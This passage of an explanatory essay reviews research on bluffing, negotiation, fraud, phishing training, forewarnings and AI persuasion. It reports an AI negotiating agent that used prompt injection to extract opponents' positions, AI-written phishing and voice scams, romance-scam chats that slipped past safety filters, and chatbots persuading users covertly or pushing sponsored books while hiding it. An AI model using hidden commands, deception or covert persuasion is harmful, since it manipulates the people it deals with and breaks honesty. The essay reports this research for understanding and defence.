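Now suppose that Ben knows exactly how often Ann bluffs, but not when. Her best strategy is to bet all her strong hands and half her worthless ones, so that a third of her bets are bluffs. When Ben calls, he loses $100 two times out of three and wins $200 the other time. On average he breaks even, just as he would by folding, so Ann wins an average of $75 per hand whatever he does.

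If Ben can see Ann's cards, bluffing is useless, and she wins the pot only when she has the strong hand, for an average of $50. Knowing her general strategy therefore saves Ben $25 per hand, and knowing which bets are bluffs saves him another $25. Ann's bluffs still earn her money against an opponent who fully understands her strategy, as long as he can't tell them apart from her real bets.

Poker programs use a far more complicated form of this principle. In 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). Two years later, Pluribus, developed by Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals in six-player games. Both programs learned mainly by playing against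 themselves and had no information about their opponents' faces or voices.

Sound betting is therefore enough to beat some of the best human players, who are presumably also good at reading people. But the professionals were playing a computer and had no faces to read either, so the matches can't show how much a professional gains from reading a nervous amateur across a table. In a 2013 study by Michael Slepian and colleagues, people who watched short silent clips of professionals placing bets could judge the quality of their poker hands slightly better than chance from the players' arm movements, but not from their faces.

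### Police crisis negotiation

Handbooks for police negotiators often quote a success rate of about 95%, where success usually means that nobody died. This seems to show extraordinary skill, especially since the person inside the building knows that the negotiator works for the police and wants them to come out.

The 95% rate is hard to interpret because there is no control group. Incidents usually involve someone suicidal, drunk or in the middle of a family dispute who has shut themselves in, rather than a hostage held for ransom or political demands. Many of these people might have come out after a few hours anyway. Armed police outside also leave them with only very poor alternatives to surrender. A good negotiator may well save lives by keeping everyone calm and giving the person time to think, but the rate can't show how many.

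### AI negotiators

Experiments with AI negotiators can repeat the same deal thousands of times, which is impossible with people. For the largest such experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over things like the price of a chair or the terms of a lease.

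Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each deal, while dominant agents got more. An agent that maximised its share of each deal could therefore still lose out by making fewer deals.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It then applied pressure by asking "How am I supposed to do that?", a question popularised by Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly and had safeguards against revealing its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than about 93% of the agents.

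All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. A person wouldn't obey a hidden command, and other tactics may not work on people either. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models sometimes got low prices through unusual moves that would probably stall a negotiation with a human. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe mixed evidence on whether people and AI agents negotiate alike.

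AI agents also provide a clean test of whether knowing the other side's priorities is enough to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Their written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they didn't reliably get better deals. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse, because the seller tended to give the buyer what they wanted without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on whether the agents had this information. Stronger models may use it better, but the result suggests that understanding what people want doesn't necessarily make someone good at manipulating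 them.

More capable models sometimes get better prices. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in December 2025. In some versions of the market, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, an advantage of roughly 12 or 13% given the average price of about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

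That advantage may not hold everywhere. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates deals between suppliers and retailers, found that giving the buyer a more capable model didn't necessarily get it a larger share, because capable models tended towards balanced deals. Perhaps they were good at finding an agreement but seldom pushed for more.

The employees in Anthropic's market didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker negotiator. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

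## How often do fraudsters succeed, and does knowing the trick protect?

A fraudster, unlike a negotiator, usually needs the target not to notice the deception, so awareness should matter more in fraud than in most other kinds of influence. Fraudsters fail with most people they try to reach, but they may do much better with those who answer the phone. In the best available experiment, about half of the older adults who spoke to a fake government agent went along with the call. Knowing about a particular scam seems to help, but general training in spotting deceptive emails has helped very little.

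### A mock scam by telephone

Real fraudsters don't publish their success rates, and surveys miss victims who didn't notice the fraud, have forgotten it or won't admit it. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) avoided these problems by running a fake scam, described in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*.

In late 2021, researchers invented a government agency and contacted 644 people already taking part in a long-running study of ageing. The participants' average age was almost 86, and the researchers had not told them about the experiment. Everyone got two letters and up to two phone calls, and the 223 people with an email address on file also got emails. The messages warned of unusual activity on a file connected with the person's retirement and health benefits. A live agent then asked them to confirm their details.

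| Response | People | Share of all 644 | Share of those who spoke to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered or phoned in | 441 | 68.5% | |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Went along with the call | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

Some of the 441 people in the first row may have recognised the scam from the letter, but others were probably out or never answer calls from strangers. A few may even have visited the fake agency's website, which recorded 246 visits, nearly all of them impossible to match to a participant. The 16.4% success rate covers everyone targeted, so the 52% success rate per conversation is more useful for measuring how well people resist a fraudster who is talking to them.

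People counted as going along with the call even if they only answered without any scepticism or confirmed that they hadn't changed their account. About 12% of the 644 gave personal information, and almost 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nobody had to send money, which would presumably have put more people off. But Yu and colleagues think a real scam would have done better, because the agent didn't use the pressure that real fraudsters use and nobody had heard of the agency.

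The people who went along with the call scored lowest on a questionnaire measuring scam awareness. The difference between them and the other two groups was modest, with a standardised effect (d) of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who went along with the call knew more about scams than the average sceptic did. The sceptics also scored highest on financial literacy. Trust and loneliness hardly differed between the groups.

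People who learn about scams may be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't prove that awareness protected anyone. Dementia doesn't seem to explain the result, since the difference in awareness remained when the researchers excluded the 82 participants who had it.

### People who report scams

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger gap between informed and uninformed people. It surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. Among those who had heard of the particular scam beforehand, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't.

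The results also depended heavily on how the fraudster reached them:

| How the scam began | Engaged | Lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 91% | 53% |
| Website | 81% | 50% |
| Email | 42% | 13% |
| Post | 40% | 12% |
| Phone | 39% | 11% |

More than half of the reports about fraud on social media can come from people who lost money, even if few of the people who meet a fraudster there lose any. Suppose that 10,000 people see an advertisement for a fake shop, and 9,900 of them scroll past. Of the 100 who place an order, 60 lose money, and 30 of those report it. If ten other people report the shop because they became suspicious, 75% of the reports will come from victims, although only 0.6% of the people who saw the advertisement lost money. A threatening phone call is harder to ignore than an advertisement, so people who just hung up may be more likely to report it.

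The survey also had a very low response rate. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people who had filed reports, and fewer than 2% took part. The median loss in the survey was $600, compared with $152 in the organisation's report on its 2018 data, so people who had lost a lot may have been keener to take part. The survey couldn't include people who never realised they had been cheated. DeLiema and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative.

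The comparison between 9% and 34% avoids some of these problems, because both groups had filed reports. But it mixes different scams. Of people who reported fake tax collectors, 3% had lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported online purchase scams. If more people had heard of the fake tax collectors, some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may come from that scam being easier to resist. Victims may also be reluctant to say they had known about the trick and paid anyway. Prior knowledge probably helps, but by less than 25 percentage points.

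Many people seem to have escaped after the scam had begun. Of those who engaged but kept their money, 71% said something had felt wrong, and only 26% had researched the offer. That feeling can come too late or be ignored. One respondent recalled suspecting a scam "very early on" but not acting on it.

About a fifth of the people who engaged said that an organisation, such as a bank, had tried to stop the scam. DeLiema and colleagues call it promising that 51% of these people kept their money, but about 57% of everyone who engaged did. The rate was most likely lower among people who got this help because cashiers and bank staff usually step in when someone is about to pay, after the fraudster has convinced them.

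### Finding the most credulous people

Herley argued that an absurd "Nigerian" email filters out sceptics. This matters because corresponding with someone who replies takes hours, and the psychologist Daniel Simons explained on WNYC Studios' *Why Nigerian Email Scams Work* that some people might respond but would never send money.

Suppose a plausible email to a million people gets 2,000 replies, and 20 of those people pay $1,500 each. If each reply costs the fraudster $20 worth of work, the fraudster collects $30,000 but spends $40,000. A sillier email gets only 100 replies, but 15 of those people pay, so the fraudster collects $22,500, spends $2,000 and makes a profit of $20,500. The success rate per reply has risen from 1% to 15%, although the fraudster has fewer victims and is no better at persuading anyone.

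These figures are invented, but there is direct evidence that fraudsters filter deliberately in romance-baiting, where they befriend or court someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in this business in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and many of those were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part.

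Workers had to find out about a target's job, family, finances and daily life in the first few conversations. Their team then continued only with people who had money and seemed susceptible, for example because they were lonely. The gangs screened targets this way because building trust takes a long time.

The interviews also suggest that most of the work requires little talent. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding people and gaining their trust, using scripts and standard training that let recruits start without experience. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. A victim might credit one brilliant manipulator with the work of several people following a manual.

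This selection gives wary people some protection, even if they couldn't win an argument with the fraudster. If they ask awkward questions early on, the fraudster has a good reason to try someone else. The protection is weaker when the fraudster wants a particular person, such as the employee who can approve a company's payments.

### Phishing

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to click on a link or reveal information such as a password. Researchers can easily test it on large numbers of people, but a click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, because someone may click out of curiosity and then close the page.

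Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared four kinds of email on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities:

| Kind of email | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

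The experts wrote one email to suit everyone in their group, while the AI system searched the web for each person and wrote an individual message. It found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Matching the experts was impressive for models from 2024, but the personal detail gave the AI system no clear advantage over one well-chosen story.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could easily be 35% or 70%. Unlike typical targets of a suspicious email, the participants had signed up for a study and expected it to send them marketing messages, although they didn't know these would be phishing. Some may have clicked because they thought the study wanted them to. The experiment shows that relevance matters a great deal to unsuspecting people, but it didn't measure how many wary people would click.

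Success rates can be much lower. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a Reuters special report, journalists sent older people emails written by chatbots, and about 11% clicked. Four of the nine emails got no clicks, even though the journalists had chosen the nine that seemed most convincing from several dozen. They point out that nobody can know the success rate of real criminals' messages.

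Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. Suspicion usually leads people to raise more false alarms. Asking the models about suspicion didn't have this effect, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to rule it out.

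### Does staff training work?

Many employers try to make their staff aware of phishing through a required annual security course and fake phishing emails that take anyone who clicks to a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 19,789 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system.

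The employees knew that their employer ran these exercises, but not when the emails would come. Each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The health system had randomly divided them into five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw one of four kinds of training, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

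On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The story in the email mattered far more:

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
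| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the fake login warning by about two-thirds, but did almost nothing against the email about vacation policy. A fraudster could more than cancel out the average benefit of training by choosing a more convincing story. Employees who had just taken the annual course clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before.

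Employees who had resisted several emails could still click on a later one. About 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the study. Hundreds avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

One reason for the poor results is that people barely looked at the training. Between 37% and 51% of sessions, depending on the type, ended immediately, and employees completed only 24% of sessions overall. Those who completed an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click than those who started one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with rather than learned anything from it. People who completed several reading sessions were more likely to click later, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get several sessions.

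Earlier trials of phishing training were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees, in which training didn't help and may have done harm. A later, smaller study by Lain's group found a small benefit, but people who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again improved just as much. Perhaps training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, and the advice adds little.

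Laboratory studies have produced much better results, probably because volunteers read the material and know they are about to judge suspicious emails, while an employee with 60 unread messages is mainly trying to get through them.

### Why a particular trick is easier to resist

General advice helps only if a person becomes suspicious at the right moment. In Levine's account, people believe messages until something triggers doubt, and a good phishing email contains little that would. An employee may know that criminals imitate personnel departments and still click on a new vacation policy, because it doesn't occur to them that this message could be fake.

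The warning signs in general advice about fraud are also common in honest messages. Real employers send urgent emails with links, and real banks phone about suspicious payments. Someone who treated every such message as fraud would miss a lot of real ones, so most people soon become less wary. Knowing a particular trick avoids much of this problem. Someone who has read that fake tax officials ask for payment in gift cards can treat any such request as fraud and almost never be wrong, since real tax officials don't ask for gift cards.

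Knowing one trick may not protect people against others. In San Diego, employees who saw an explanation of the email they had fallen for did no better overall than those who got general advice. The emails in later months usually used a different pretext. Similarly, the students who learned to recognise lies about exam cheating lost their advantage when the lies were about something else. The San Diego trial wasn't designed to test whether people would recognise the same email a second time, where knowing the trick should help most.

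The psychologist Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested this more directly in a field experiment published in 2014. They warned past victims of telemarketing fraud about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer phoned them with a mock scam. Warnings about the same scam and about a different one both made people less likely to accept. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while those warned about a different one more often just expressed doubts. However, only the warning about the same scam lost some of its effect over time.

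Knowing about a specific trick seems to help people resist it more firmly while the knowledge is fresh, and general warnings can help when someone delivers them personally to people who have good reason to listen. (This does not cover experiments on warnings about ordinary persuasion, which measure attitudes.) This suggests that a bank should tell customers about the scam criminals are using this week rather than give an annual lecture on vigilance.

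### Scams run by AI

AI-generated voices can now make scam calls about as convincingly as people can, at least in recordings. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults each listen to or read one call and say whether they would comply. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might.

As with phishing emails, compliance depended heavily on the story. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, reports the highest compliance, 36%, for a call in which a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress. Requests for help or donations did much better than calls about a bank card or an email account. Human voices reached 33% with the donation scam and 24% with one about a grandmother and the police.

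These figures come from survey answers and include people who were unsure. A listener with nothing at stake may be more cautious than someone who thinks a relative is in danger, or may overestimate how willing they would be to pay. The figures are better for comparing voices and stories than for predicting how many people would lose money.

Trying to hear whether a caller is a machine offers little protection. Participants correctly identified about 70% of the AI voices, but they also mistook between 54% and 76% of the human callers for AI. People who often used AI were no better at telling the difference. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners mistook AI recordings with hesitations and breathing sounds for human ones, and flat or overly polished human recordings for AI.

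Correctly judging whether the voice was human might not have helped much. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not people thought the caller was human. Hanging up and phoning the sister is a better defence.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger of current AI voice scams is their low cost, not any superhuman ability to persuade. By their estimate, a fraudster who paid callers American wages would lose $27 an hour, while one who used the best AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3. The comparison is less relevant to gangs that use forced labour, and the profits are small enough that slightly different assumptions could turn them into losses. But AI is likely to get cheaper, and a machine can call thousands of people at once.

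Some evidence suggests that AI can also build trust better than people over a longer period. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants exchange messages with two partners for a week. Participants thought both were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human operator. The size of this gap is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. Nobody had warned them that either partner might want something from them, and a professional fraudster might have done better than the study's human operators.

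The researchers then ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of these conversations consist of friendly, sympathetic messages that would be harmless if the sender were honest. A wary person may also have nothing suspicious to notice until the sender asks for money.

### Madoff and the investigators who didn't check

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York financier, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff investigate financial fraud, looked into his business repeatedly from 1992 onwards but didn't discover the scheme until he confessed in December 2008.

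The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated how this had happened. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports that the agency had received six substantial complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations. One complaint, which it received in several versions, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Madoff's returns were implausibly steady, and he claimed to trade more options than the market could have supplied.

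Madoff had some skill at handling investigators. According to the Lincoln Daily News, one examiner described him as charming except when he was angry with the examiners, and he dropped the names of senior SEC officials. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that he credited his "gut feel" when examiners asked how he timed the market so well. SEC staff caught him in contradictions and lies, but either ignored them or asked him to explain and accepted answers that made little sense.

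The investigators were also looking for the wrong thing. In two of the examinations they concentrated on front-running, in which a broker profits by trading just ahead of clients. In the last investigation they mostly considered whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They were aware targets in the sense that they suspected him of something, but in most of their questions they assumed that his trades were real.

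Anyone could have tested that assumption without judging Madoff's character. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of who holds which American shares. In January 2005, one Madoff account statement showed $2.5 billion in shares of large companies, but Time reports that DTC's records showed less than $18 million for his whole firm.

The SEC came close several times to checking whether Madoff was really trading. In 1992, its staff looked at records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), but got them from Madoff. Later, examiners drafted a request for independent trading data but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. A financial institution that Madoff said he used to process his trades reported no activity in his account for the period in question, and nobody followed up. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number on a Friday and expected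 them to expose him on Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later said, according to the ABA Journal, but the investigators never called DTC. After his confession, an SEC lawyer needed only a few days and a phone call to DTC to confirm that he hadn't invested his clients' money.

Several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. They didn't have to prove fraud, since an investor can turn down anything that doesn't make sense. The SEC staff seem to have felt they needed a strong case before troubling a respected man's business partners, and many of them were too inexperienced to see how strong the case already was.

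The SEC's failed investigations made Madoff's fraud more convincing. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his business, and some were reassured because they assumed that professionals had checked it.

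## How much does a warning weaken persuasion?

A warning usually removes part of a message's persuasive effect, perhaps half of it in the best recent experiments. Studies of fraud and interrogation can't isolate the effect of awareness very well, because people who know the tricks tend to differ from those who don't in many other ways. Experiments on forewarning avoid this problem by giving everyone the same message but warning only some participants, chosen at random.

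### Three comparisons

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments on forewarning from the 1960s to the 1990s. In a typical experiment, researchers told students they would soon hear an argument for something they opposed, such as a compulsory exam before graduation. The students heard it within 15 minutes, while the warning was still fresh.

The table shows their three main results. A negative effect means that warned people ended up further from the message's position than the comparison group did.

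| Warned people who... | Compared with people who... | Studies | Average effect (d) | 95% interval, allowing for differences between studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had received the message | received it without a warning | 17 | −0.38 | −0.63 to −0.22 |
| had received the message | received neither | 7 | 0.21 | −0.15 to 0.61 |
| were still waiting for it | had no warning | 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.58 |

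The first result, −0.38, is the effect of the warning itself. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this means the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned people. The second result suggests that the message still had some effect on warned people, though the interval includes zero.

Combining these figures does not give a reliable estimate of how much a warning weakens a message. If warned people moved 0.21 and unwarned people moved 0.38 further, the message alone would have an effect of 0.59, and the warning would have removed about two-thirds of it. However, the averages come from different sets of experiments, and only five experiments made both comparisons. Each effect also depends on how widely answers varied in that experiment, so the same d can represent different amounts of actual change.

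Results differ greatly even among experiments that compared warned people with both an unwarned group and a group that heard no message. In a 1986 experiment, the warned group ended up 0.54 below the unwarned group and 0.85 above the group that heard no message, so the warning removed about 39% of the message's effect. In a 1974 experiment about joining the Peace Corps, warned students were more persuaded than unwarned ones.

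The third figure, 0.37, doesn't belong in the sum either, because it describes people's opinions before they had heard any arguments. This advance agreement was temporary. When researchers told participants that the message had been cancelled, the effect fell to 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

### Why warnings have these effects

The best-supported explanation for resistance is counter-arguing, in which a warned person starts thinking of objections and then listens to the message more critically. In three experiments that kept people busy with another task between the warning and the message, the warning had no significant effect. In three others, people wrote down their thoughts during the interval, and resistance was stronger than usual (d = −0.64). A few minutes' delay also increased resistance when people cared about the topic.

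This suggests that a manipulator can counter a warning by leaving the target no time to think. For example, a fraudster who insists that the victim stay on the line may weaken the effect of any warning the victim has heard.

Another explanation is reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom to choose when someone seems to threaten it. If reactance were the main reason people resist, they should resist more after learning that a speaker intends to change their minds than after learning only the topic and the speaker's position. Wood and Quinn found almost no difference (−0.45 and −0.42).

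Reactance seems to matter when the message itself is pushy. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which combined 33 studies, found that language threatening people's freedom slightly increased reactance (a correlation of 0.20). Anger and negative thoughts had similarly small negative correlations with persuasion (−0.23 and −0.18). A polite manipulator can probably avoid most of this resistance.

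The advance agreement seems to come instead from fear of seeming gullible. Someone who expects to lose an argument can save face by moving towards the other side first, and then feel that the speaker hardly changed their mind. Consistent with this, Wood and Quinn found considerable advance agreement when people expected to hear an expert (d = 0.71) and none when they expected someone like themselves (d = −0.04). Distracting people didn't prevent it, so it probably requires little thought. However, few of the experiments measured people's motives directly.

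If this explanation is right, a reputation for being irresistible could win a manipulator some agreement before the conversation starts. But the agreement is shallow, and it doesn't seem to make people easier to persuade once they hear the arguments.

### Personal stakes

Warnings work much better when the topic matters to people. Six experiments compared topics that mattered a lot to participants with topics that mattered less. For example, some students learned that their university would soon introduce an unwelcome policy, and others learned that it would do so years later. The average effect of a warning was −0.92 when the stakes were high and −0.01 when they were low.

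The direction of this difference is more credible than its size. Two of the experiments had only 10 and 20 people in each high-stakes group and found very large effects of −2.31 and −2.70. The other four found high-stakes effects from −0.17 to −1.32, and in one of them the warning worked better on the less important topic.

Still, the result makes sense if resistance depends on counter-arguing, because thinking of objections takes effort. A house buyer who hears that the seller exaggerates has good reason to make that effort, but someone choosing between two soaps may not bother.

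### Practice against weak arguments

A warning leaves people to come up with their own objections. Inoculation gives them some practice by exposing them to a weakened argument against their view, usually with a rebuttal. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines.

McGuire studied beliefs that almost everyone held and nobody had needed to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. A strong attack on this belief easily weakened it in people who had only read more arguments for brushing, but less so in those who had read a weak attack and a rebuttal.

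In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the available research and found that inoculated people resisted later persuasion better than people with no preparation (d = 0.43). The advantage over people who had read only supporting arguments was smaller (d = 0.22). Inoculation worked about equally well whether the later attack used arguments people had already seen rebutted or new ones on the same topic, which suggests that people learn more than a set of prepared answers.

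The effect of 0.43 is close to that of a simple warning, but the studies used different topics and methods, so the similarity doesn't show that inoculation and warnings work equally well. Inoculation also requires someone to know in advance which belief a manipulator will attack.

Newer versions try to avoid this by teaching people about tactics. In the online game *Bad News*, players spread false stories using fake experts and emotional language, and afterwards they rate misleading posts as less reliable. But, as in lie detection, people can become more suspicious without becoming better judges. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of such games in 2023, they found that players had mostly become more inclined to call any news false, including true news.

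### Learning that you were fooled

Many people think of manipulation as something that works on other people, so they may ignore a warning even if they believe it. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested a way to overcome this. They taught students to tell advertisements with genuine experts from those with fake ones, such as a model dressed as a professional. After the training, the students found the fake experts less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive, so they hadn't simply become more cynical.

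The training worked best when students first saw from their own responses that they could be fooled. They rated an advertisement, and the researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even slightly convincing had fallen for a fake expert. Telling students that such advertisements fool people was less effective.

The San Diego phishing exercises used much the same principle but helped very little. This was probably in part because many employees skipped the lesson, while the students had to take part.

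### Warnings about AI

Chatbots raise the same question, and they can answer a target's objections instead of delivering a fixed message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic before and after talking to an AI model instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a few sentences explaining that language models can be wrong, may present only one side of an issue, and may be instructed to persuade or manipulate.

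In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced their movement towards the AI's side by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 issues, such as gun control or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced movement by 3.23 points. The second estimate was much less precise and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

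Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for. Their movement fell by 3.50 points rather than 3.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the extra information helped little because the AI's side became obvious as soon as it started arguing. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest extra benefit.

Orchinik and Rand estimate from both experiments combined that warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). When they combined the same results in raw points, the reduction was 2.06 points. That looks much smaller, since it is only 24% of the 8.42 points that people moved on average without a warning.

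The two calculations differ because the AI moved people by very different amounts on different topics. Suppose a warning halves the shift on two topics, from 4 points to 2 on the first and from 12 points to 6 on the second. The reductions are then 2 points and 6 points. If the first result is much more precise, a meta-analysis gives it more weight, and the combined reduction might be 2.4 points. Dividing that by 8 points, the simple average shift without a warning, gives 30%, although the true reduction was 50% on both topics.

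Something similar probably happened here. The combined figure of 2.06 is close to the 1.81 from the first, more precise experiment, while the average of 8.42 seems to give the second experiment more weight.

The 48% figure could be too high or too low. The second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to move unusually far, the warning would look more effective than it was, and the calculation would also tend to give that topic more weight. But everyone in the experiments had the persuasive conversation, so some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one the second time, and the AI usually argued in that direction. If this explains some of the movement, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

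"About half" is therefore a reasonable but rough summary. People still moved about half as far as usual, even though they had just read that the AI might be trying to manipulate them. The warning didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning would also make people resist an AI that was telling them something true and useful.

### Hidden persuasion is not always stronger

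Hiding an attempt to persuade may avoid any resistance a warning would create, but it also limits what the persuader can say. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), one open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, it began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, such as when someone asked about jobs or the economy. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for the full eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

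The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The main difference between the groups was how much argument they encountered, so these results don't mean that people prefer to know they are being persuaded. About 40% of the hidden group never saw any mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage conversations about economics. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open group also gave their final answers immediately after the conversation, while people in the hidden group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier.

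Adjusting for this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Among people the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. It was about 0.14 among those who had an opening for such a conversation within a day of the final survey, though that group wasn't chosen at random. The rest of the gap may remain because a passing remark is much less convincing than a sustained argument.

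Another experiment on the same platform supports this. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some of them without announcing any aim. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and most of the effect remained three weeks later. So persuasion without an announced aim can work when people discuss the subject at length, but people easily detect the attempt when a chatbot keeps bringing up politics unprompted. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

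People in the open conversation clearly recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their minds. The experiment can't show how much their awareness reduced the effect, because nobody had an equally long and forceful conversation without noticing its purpose.

### A chatbot that sells books

Shopping gives a hidden persuader far better opportunities, because every conversation is about what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and used five leading AI models of the time to promote them in different ways.

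Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the shop had promoted. The table's last column shows the average share of correct guesses, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Put them first in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
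| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

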